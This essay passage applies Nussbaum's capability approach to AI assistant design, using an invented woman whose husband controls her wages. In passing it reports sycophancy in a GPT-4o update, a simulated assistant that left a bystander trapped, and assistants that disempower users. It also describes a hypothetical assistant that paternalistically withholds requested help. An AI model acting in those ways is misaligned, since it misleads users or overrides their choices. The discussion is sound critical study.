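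Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have developers aim at the ideal of a good assistant, as the people affected come to define it, instead of at preferences. Such an assistant isn't certain that it knows what a person wants. It helps her make an informed choice without trying to optimize her life, puts her values ahead of her immediate requests when the two conflict, and may refuse to harm others. This describes good conduct fairly well, but it doesn't settle what she is owed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Sen and Nussbaum's work to criticize preferences, but their own ideal includes no list of capabilities and no thresholds.

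Other researchers build on the capability approach itself. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a formal model of what it means for an AI system to assist someone. They write a person's functionings as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x is her resources, s is the conditions of her society, c is her own characteristics, such as strong legs or good sight, and f is the way she uses what she has. Her freedom is the set of all the combinations of functionings she could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them. They also give everyone a claim to function above a threshold in several separate areas of life.

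London and Heidari think that to assist someone, a system must both fill a gap in her capabilities and help her with projects that matter to her. Otherwise, a system meant to help may be paternalistic or dominate her. Their model is for the people who design and assess a system. They don't currently intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems if someone tries.

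In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) similarly use Nussbaum's list to assess AI tools, particularly in medicine. They regard a tool as ethically controversial if it negatively affects central capabilities. To check this, an assessor looks at conversion factors, which are the personal, social and environmental conditions that let someone turn a resource into something she can do. A bicycle greatly expands what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but not in a desert. Likewise, a budgeting app adds little to the options of a woman who has no bank account. Ratti and Graves are assessing the tool, so they don't need to decide which of a user's preferences are adaptive.

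*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) also gives capabilities a central place, in an economy where AI can do much of the valuable intellectual work. Ruan measures the value of a system or policy by what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, and argues that gains elsewhere cannot make up for a shortfall below certain critical thresholds. These thresholds set a floor for firms, governments and national accounts, but they would give an engineer little help in deciding how a chatbot should answer a question about groceries.

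*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes much less use of the capability approach, citing London and Heidari's model as one example of a richer account of value. It mainly objects that a record of preferences mixes values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Economists have tried to fix this by "laundering" preferences to remove biases, but the paper replies that somebody must first decide what counts as a bias. Nussbaum made much the same objection to Brandt's therapy.

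One method they recommend asks people what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. In a trial, an AI interviewer asked Americans how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants started with an instruction from the Bible and ended up describing something more general, such as giving her a chance to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another. In a representative sample, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is a good way to get past slogans, but it doesn't remove adaptation. A woman who has always paid attention to whether her husband will be angry may sincerely describe that as keeping the peace, and participants with similar marriages may judge it wise.

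Two papers from 2026 approach the problem without starting from Nussbaum's list. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. To avoid paternalism, they propose that users decide which goals a system pursues for them. A user could ask for guidance towards her own long-term aims, or for a system that just follows instructions. This protects most people well, but is less effective for someone with an adaptive preference, because she may have set her long-term aims low too.

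Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences are always partly a product of interaction, including with AI, so developers should govern how a system changes what people want. They cite feminist scholarship on how unequal power shapes preferences about work, care and obedience. Their conditions for acceptable influence include that people endorse the changes on reflection, that the changes have a sound basis in knowledge, and that they leave people more empowered. These conditions would rule out flattery and manipulation. But they apply to changes, so a user whose preferences have been the same since her marriage may meet most of them by default.

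### Assistants trained to keep options open

Some engineers have tried to avoid the question of what people want by training assistants to increase what people can do. They call this ability empowerment and measure it, roughly, by how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of n outcomes has log₂ n bits of empowerment, so eight outcomes give 3 bits and two give 1.

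Like capability, this measure depends on the options she has, regardless of which she will take. But it treats all options alike. A woman who can choose among eight television channels gets 3 bits from that choice, while being able to decide whether her wages go into her own account gives her 1. An assistant that maximized the total would therefore add channels first. Nussbaum made the same objection to valuing freedom in general.

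*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant. The assistant learns to write only the predictable parts and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. To choose the stopping point, the researchers take existing human-written code and use a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. They train the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stays above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, each given the pieces before it, then the probability of the whole continuation falls from 0.95 to 0.86, 0.68 and 0.34 as each piece is added. The assistant therefore learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth.

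In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31 per cent more often. In tests with a simulated programmer on difficult problems, it raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a conventionally trained assistant. These results are encouraging for programming, where the predictable parts of the work are usually boring.

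In everyday life, predictable actions are often habits, and adaptive preferences are habits too. If a woman has given her husband her wages every Friday for ten years, the next payment is about as predictable as anything she does. A banking assistant that automated her predictable decisions and left her the uncertain ones would make the transfer for her. Ellis and colleagues didn't propose this use, but it shows that an assistant can leave people their uncertain choices without giving them choices they have never had.

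Maximizing options can also conflict with what people reasonably want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. The paper accepts that an assistant shouldn't get in the way of that choice. It also raises the question of whose options the assistant should increase. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a simulated assistant that helped a user on a grid while a bystander started out trapped in a corner. The assistant learned to leave the bystander there, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner and freeing the bystander brought no benefit.

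Other researchers test assistants that people already use. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests in which a simulated student asks for guidance on a problem but not the answer, and an assistant scores well if it gives useful help and leaves the student to finish. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real use, found that conversations with assistants carry a meaningful potential to disempower people. It also raises the possibility that training assistants for users' short-term satisfaction encourages this. A search of recent papers found no test of an AI system on adaptive preferences, though one may exist.

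### Fifty pounds a week

Rekha, an invented user, earns £320 a week cleaning offices. Her husband keeps her wages and has been giving her £70 a week to feed the four of them. She tells an AI assistant that he will now give her £50 and asks how to make it last.

The first assistant does what she asked and gives her seven cheap dinners and a shopping list that comes to £49. It treats her as competent to run her own home, but it also treats her husband's decision as fixed. If she doesn't know that she could have her pay sent somewhere else, she won't find out from this reply.

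The second assistant classifies her willingness to live on £50 as adaptive and discounts her request. It leaves out the meal plan and tells her to open a bank account and consider leaving her husband. She still has to cook dinner tonight, and next time she will probably not mention him, so the assistant will have less information about her situation.

Nussbaum's rule doesn't support the second assistant, because it applies only to constitutional principles. Rekha also hasn't expressed a preference against owning property or controlling her pay. She has asked how to cope with £50, and a woman who was furious about the arrangement might ask the same thing.

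The third assistant gives her the meal plan first. As a modest floor, it points out if £50 won't buy enough food for four people and mentions where families can get free food. It then adds, in a sentence or two, that in many countries her wages are legally hers, that she may be able to have them paid into an account in her own name, and that some services give confidential advice about money and control at home. It offers to explain any of this and otherwise leaves the matter alone.

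In London and Heidari's terms, the meal plan improves how Rekha uses her resources, while an account of her own would give her more resources to choose from. They also count information as a resource, so the two extra sentences add to her resources even if she doesn't act on them. The value of that information depends on how her husband would react. If he would hit her for opening an account, she has learned about an option she can't safely take, and the assistant hasn't provided what Nussbaum calls a combined capability.

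The third reply is the best, mainly because it doesn't depend on a theory about Rekha's mind. The assistant can include the same two sentences whenever a user mentions that somebody else controls her pay, just as a government can open a literacy class without asking why anyone voted against it. Rekha may answer that she and her husband agreed to save her wages for a deposit on a flat. The assistant can then help with the saving, and reading the two sentences will have taken her only a few seconds.

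Her husband may read her phone, so the assistant should probably ask whether she can talk privately before it goes into detail about the offer. If the assistant repeated the offer every week, she would reasonably take it as criticism of her marriage. It should make the offer only once unless something changes, for example if she writes that the children are going hungry or that she is afraid.

The developer also has to train an assistant to answer like this. If Rekha rates replies by how quickly they solve her problem, she may prefer the first assistant, and a system trained on such ratings will resemble it. A minimum requirement for replies would keep the extra sentences in, but someone has to choose that requirement, and the choice needs its own justification.

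Now suppose the husband is the user, and he asks for a £50 meal plan to show his wife, Rekha, that the amount is enough. An assistant that considers only his goals will help him and overlook her interests. The assistant can still give him the recipes, since the family has to eat, but it can also tell him if £50 is too little and decline to help him stop Rekha from being paid directly.

### The same behaviour, three explanations

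Even a system with years of Rekha's messages and bank records couldn't read her preferences straight from them. A standard way to infer preferences from behaviour, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticize, assumes that people choose better options more often, with

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

Here β measures how consistently a person picks the better option. If β is 1 and Rekha hands over her wages nine weeks out of ten, handing them over must have a utility about 2.2 higher than keeping them, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The system infers that she prefers to hand them over.

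But suppose that keeping the wages leads to a row, or worse, and that this lowers her utility by 5 units. From the same nine weeks out of ten, the system would now infer that, apart from the row, she prefers keeping her wages by 5 − 2.2 = 2.8 units. The inference has changed only because the system was given a different assumption about her options.

A third possibility is that she really prefers to hand over her wages, but only because she has never known a marriage in which a wife kept them. She would behave the same way under the first explanation, so more records of the same kind won't separate the two. Evidence of what she does when her options change would help, but an assistant seldom sees it. A human official has similar trouble telling adapted preferences from other preferences, but he can at least visit the house.

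The assistant could ask Rekha. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the governance of humanlike AI, proposes looking at how a user reached a decision: whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own and whether she was able to disagree. It points out that someone under coercion may state her decision firmly, so her agreement isn't evidence that she is free. A social worker who sees a client every month could sensibly ask about these things, but in a chat about groceries the questions would feel like an interrogation. The answers also depend on the wording. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form their preferences when someone asks for them. Rekha may answer "How do you two share your money?" differently from "Does your husband let you keep any of it?", and the choice of question may perhaps change how she feels about him afterwards.

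Without good evidence, a system that has to classify users will probably rely on clues such as a name, a religion, poor spelling or a low income. Suppose 1,000 women send messages like Rekha's. Of these, 300 have husbands who would stop them from keeping their pay, and 700 share their money by agreement. A classifier that is right about 80 per cent of each group flags 240 of the first group and 140 of the second. So 37 per cent of the women it flags have nothing wrong with their arrangements, and it misses 60 women who need help.

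The errors would also affect some users more than others. A cleaner with an Indian name might get a lecture, while an accountant whose husband takes her salary might get only the recipes. Language models learn from what people write, and that includes the stereotype Narayan calls the "dupe of patriarchy". *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025), which takes its definition of poverty from the capability approach, studies how people express such bias in language. It doesn't measure how assistants judge their users, but it gives developers a reason to check. Developers could easily test this by sending an assistant Rekha's message many times with different names, jobs and spelling ability, and seeing whether the replies differ. The third assistant should pass easily, because only the husband's control of the wages prompts its extra sentences.

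### Getting used to the assistant

An assistant that people consult every day can also cause adaptive preferences. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that some people who rely on AI for long enough will find it harder to think without it, and will come to experience their dependence as a preference. The paper calls this preference inversion and distinguishes it from sensible delegation, in which a person could still do the task herself or understands what she has given up. This is still a theory, but if it is right, these people would adapt their preferences as the fox did, in response to constant help instead of an obstacle.

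By that test, Rekha can let an assistant plan her dinners for years without a problem, since she knows how to cook. It would be more worrying if she could no longer judge whether £50 was enough. Ruan adds a commercial version of the worry, that a system may become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. A company selling the assistant would then see high satisfaction and regular use, and would have no obvious reason to look further.

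If the third assistant's two sentences lead Rekha to open an account, and a year later she is glad she did, her gladness is open to the same doubt as that of the women near Mahabubnagar, because the assistant may have changed the standard by which she judges. Asking her whether she is satisfied won't resolve that doubt. *Who's in Charge?* recommends interviewing users and following them over many conversations, and researchers could use such a study to ask about capabilities directly. They could give some volunteers an assistant that only complies and others one that also mentions options, then send a human interviewer six months later. The interviewer would ask each woman whether she knows how to have her wages paid to her, whether she could do it safely if she wanted to, and whether she can still manage her budget without the assistant. A woman who answers yes to all three and still gives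 her husband the money would count as a success.

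## Would a political justification of the list cover an AI developer?

Somebody at a company has to decide that Rekha's assistant will tell her about her right to her own wages. Nussbaum, by contrast, offers her list of capabilities as the basis of constitutional guarantees. Citizens adopt these guarantees for themselves and can later amend them, and the guarantees bind a government that answers to those citizens. A developer could train an assistant to apply the same list in a hundred countries, but much of Nussbaum's defence of the list depends on who adopts it and how.

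### What a developer lacks

The most obvious difference is that users can't vote a developer out. If a parliament sets the threshold for schooling too low, parents can campaign against it at the next election. A company answers to its owners and to whatever regulators it has, and Rekha has little influence over either.

A developer's users also share no constitution. A nun and an atheist in one country have a reason to look for an overlapping consensus, because they have to live under the same institutions, but users in Leeds and Lagos don't have that reason. Nussbaum thinks her list is a good basis for political principles in every country, but in her 2003 article on fundamental entitlements she separates justifying the list from implementing it. Even if the list is right for a nation that has not adopted it, outsiders may usually only try to persuade that nation. She also lets each nation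 set its own thresholds, whereas a developer would have to set them itself, for example by deciding how much control over money a wife is owed. If it followed local law instead, it would protect women least in the countries that treat them worst.

A weight inside a trained model is also much harder to dispute than a clause in a constitution. Suppose an assistant gives what Rekha says about her marriage 40% of the weight it gives to other users' statements. Her reply will have more about bank accounts and less about dinner, but she can't tell that her statements were discounted because she has no other reply to compare it with. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warn that a system meant to help people flourish can become paternalistic if it contains hidden beliefs about how to live and pushes users towards a narrow set of values.

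Nussbaum distinguishes persuading from imposing. The two sentences about Rekha's wages are closer to persuasion, because she can read them, disagree and go back to her shopping list. A hidden weight changes what she gets without giving her anything to disagree with.

### What a private body may do

Private bodies, however, may hold views of the good life that a state may not. Rawls's restrictions apply to a society's basic institutions, not to the churches and universities within it. A women's refuge could offer an assistant that urges every user to keep control of her pay without making anyone who disagreed a second-class citizen, so Nussbaum's complaint against Raz would not apply. Terlazzo thinks a state may not call a citizen's convictions false, partly because a state has no conscience of its own to exercise. That reason hardly applies to a charity whose founders set it up as a matter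 of conscience.

In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum says that multinational corporations have some responsibility for promoting capabilities in the countries where they operate. But she is thinking of things like education and the local environment, and a company can pay for a school without deciding which of its customers' wishes to discount.

Users can also delete an app at any time, whereas citizens like the nun have to live under their country's constitution.

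Finally, a developer can't avoid having some standard. If it counts every rater's preference equally, it has chosen subjective welfarism. Edelman and colleagues note that even finding out what people prefer requires a view of what matters. The number of possible comparisons is infinite, so someone has to choose which ones to ask about. A developer that asks Rekha whether a reply solved her problem will learn something different from one that asks whether she now knows more about her options.

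This last argument is correct, but it permits a developer only to choose a standard, not to choose any standard it likes. Someone who prints a ballot has to list the candidates in some order, and should use one that he could defend to all of them, such as an order drawn by lot. Similarly, a developer that needs a standard has reason to choose one that it can defend openly to users who disagree about how to live.

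### A billion users a month

The arguments about private bodies and about leaving work well for the refuge but less well for a general assistant with very wide reach. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, more than one billion people use standalone AI systems each month.

A woman who consults the refuge's assistant knows whose advice she is getting, and she can get other advice elsewhere. But a general assistant may also be used in her bank's website, her daughter's homework software and the council's housing office. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that it expects AI to become a foundation for society comparable to "basic internet infrastructure", and that it therefore imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary. If the comparison is right, a developer can't claim all the freedom of a private club.

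Rawls began with society's basic institutions partly because they affect people so deeply and from so early in life. A girl who grows up asking one assistant about school, money and marriage may be affected almost as deeply. The assistant can't tax her or put her in prison, though, and newspapers with millions of readers are free to take sides. But a newspaper prints the same editorial for everyone, so its critics can read it and reply, while an assistant writes to each person privately. A developer whose assistant reaches many people therefore seems to have a duty to justify its standard publicly, even if it doesn't have all the duties of a state.

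Being able to leave protects people only if they know they have a reason to. Suppose an assistant secretly discounts the preferences of 1,000 women. A hundred of them notice that the replies are odd, forty of those know of another assistant, and half of the forty find that it does much the same. Only twenty women benefit from leaving, and the developer could easily mistake a loss of 2 per cent for ordinary turnover. Leaving also doesn't help someone who never chose the system. If the housing office uses it to rank applicants, it affects Rekha even if she doesn't use it herself.

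Another problem is specific to adaptive preferences. A user who sees nothing wrong with her husband controlling her pay may find the extra sentences irritating and switch to an assistant that only gives her recipes. Competition would then reward the developer that left them out. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement metrics" for a platform, then "daily active users" for the company and "quarterly revenue" in the market. Nobody can tell from the quarterly figures whether the assistant Rekha left had insulted her or told her something useful.

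### What developers have published

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets rules for how its models should behave. The latest version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values. The model should do what people actually intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency (people's ability to make their own decisions) and act with care. These are standards for the model's conduct rather than a list of what users are owed, though OpenAI's idea of agency has something in common with Nussbaum's practical reason.

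OpenAI writes in the new version of its Model Spec that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The blogger thezvi quotes this passage and OpenAI's alternative in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. It can raise these with her, for example before she sends an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

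This is close to Harsanyi's informed preferences, except that the user informs herself and makes the decision. It would forbid the assistant that withheld Rekha's meal plan and told her to consider leaving her husband, but allow the one that gave her the plan and mentioned her wages. It also counts against hidden weights, as does another passage reported in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, in which OpenAI writes that a user should never have to wonder whether she would have got a better answer without personalization. Rekha would have good reason to wonder if an assistant secretly discounted what she said.

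Earlier versions had similar aims. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wanted to avoid "steering users with an agenda" while still giving them critical feedback. That October, OpenAI (2025) said it aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible.

OpenAI does not leave everything to the user, however. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a section called "Respect real-world ties" at the root level, so neither users nor developers can override it. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This resembles a guaranteed minimum of affiliation, the seventh item on Nussbaum's list. A man who says he would rather talk to ChatGPT than to his friends can't turn the rule off. OpenAI could defend the rule without claiming that friendship makes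 a life good, since it restricts what the company's product does to him and leaves him free to avoid his friends.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Reliance on Claude is treated as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. That rule is sensible for someone who wants working code and has no interest in learning to program, but like other tests of reflection, it may also allow a lifelong habit of deference.

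Published rules give users grounds for complaint, but they don't show how a model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025) finds significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do, and gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of its guidelines. OpenAI has helpfully published tests for compliance with its rules, but a developer that claims authority over a billion people's options needs somebody else to run the tests as well.

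### Asking the public

Even if users can't elect a developer, it can ask them what they think of its rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. The release notes for September 2025 mention clearer wording about the confidentiality of developers' instructions and several other improvements based on public input. However, *SpecEval* gives us reason not to assume that these changes to the rules altered ChatGPT's answers.

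In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, tested how public input affects a model. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them, and the researchers trained an experimental model on the result. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it was about as capable. Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disability rights from this work to the rules for its commercial models. Public input can therefore change a model, though the company still decided which principle to keep.

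These experiments are consultations, and they give a developer much less authority than an election would. A thousand people are about one for every million monthly users of AI systems. A sample that small can still measure opinion fairly accurately if it is well chosen, but it doesn't let the other users remove the people who make the decisions. The developer writes the questions and decides what to do about the answers. Respondents may also agree partly out of habit, since those who use ChatGPT every day may have come to think that an assistant ought to behave as it does.

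Consultation is more valuable for finding objections. If 3 per cent of respondents say that a rule would endanger them at home, the developer has learned something important, even if the other 97 per cent are happy with the rule. The developer should consider the objectors' reasons as well as the size of the majority.

### A floor, a weight or a default

A developer that wanted to use the capabilities standard openly could do so in three ways. It could guarantee some minimum that no user can switch off, tell users that it weights their preferences, or choose a starting behaviour that each user can change. Here is what each would mean for Rekha, and what the developer would need in order to justify it:

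| Design | What happens to Rekha | What would make it legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed floor** | The assistant always warns her if £50 won't feed four people, and never helps her husband to block her pay. | Contents that people with very different views could accept, outside checks, and a way to get a bad rule changed |
| **Disclosed weight** | The assistant tells her that it is giving her request less weight, and why. | Good evidence about Rekha herself, and a way for her to correct it |
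| **Default she can change** | The assistant mentions her right to her wages unless she asks it not to. | A setting she knows about and can easily change, and some assurance that the choice is hers |

The floor should be short because nobody can opt out of it, so it needs the strongest public justification. Rekha's husband may believe that wives owe obedience, but he can still use the assistant for everything except taking her wages, and the developer can explain the restriction by saying that the wages are hers. A floor for play would be much harder to explain to a Puritan in another country. A developer could gain some authority by starting from human rights treaties that its users' governments have ratified, as Burchardt and Vizard did in Britain. It would be better still for legislatures to set the floor, except where a legislature wanted assistants to keep wives obedient. Laukkonen and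 colleagues recommend many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single institution, which would make it less likely that one bad decision affected everybody.

Disclosure does little to justify the weight. To be honest about it, the developer would have to tell Rekha something like "we are taking your request less seriously because women in your position often get used to too little", which she would reasonably find insulting. If she can remove the weight by objecting, it is a default. If she can't, the developer needs reliable evidence about how she came to her views, and a few messages about groceries don't provide it.

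Weighting a user's preferences is easy to justify when the weights come from the user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec in which a user is comparing job offers. The model may give weight to priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets her correct them. Nothing in the example would allow the model to discount predictable hours after deciding that she wants them only because her husband expects dinner at six.

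A public body could also justify weights for a decision about many people. A council might give overcrowded families extra points on its housing list, publish the points and hear appeals. But those weights depend on how badly off people are, so they don't discount anybody's preferences. The council's authority to set them comes from its voters, so a developer that supplied the software would have no right to add weights of its own.

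The default needs the least justification because a user who dislikes it can turn it off, but the developer has to be careful about what counts as turning it off. thezvi reports that in OpenAI's system a user must explicitly override a user-level principle, whereas hints from the context can be enough to override a guideline. Only an explicit request should remove the sentences about wages. Otherwise the assistant might stop mentioning Rekha's rights because she readily defers to her husband, and that deference is the habit the default was meant to address.

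Most people never change a default, so the developer still has considerable influence over users and should publish its reasons for choosing the default. Rekha's husband could also pick up her phone and turn off the sentences about wages in a few seconds, and the assistant would record this as her choice.

She might want to protect herself against that in advance. OpenAI discusses a user who asks ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate cake, the model asks whether he wants to make an exception and orders the cake if he confirms. thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this. It hardly matters for cake, but suppose Rekha has opened her own account and told the assistant to make her wait a day before closing it. If her husband stands over her and tells her to confirm the exception, OpenAI's rule doesn't protect her, because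 the assistant follows her latest instruction. A compulsory delay of a day would give her time to be alone. A year's delay would be harder to justify, since she might have changed her mind for reasons of her own.
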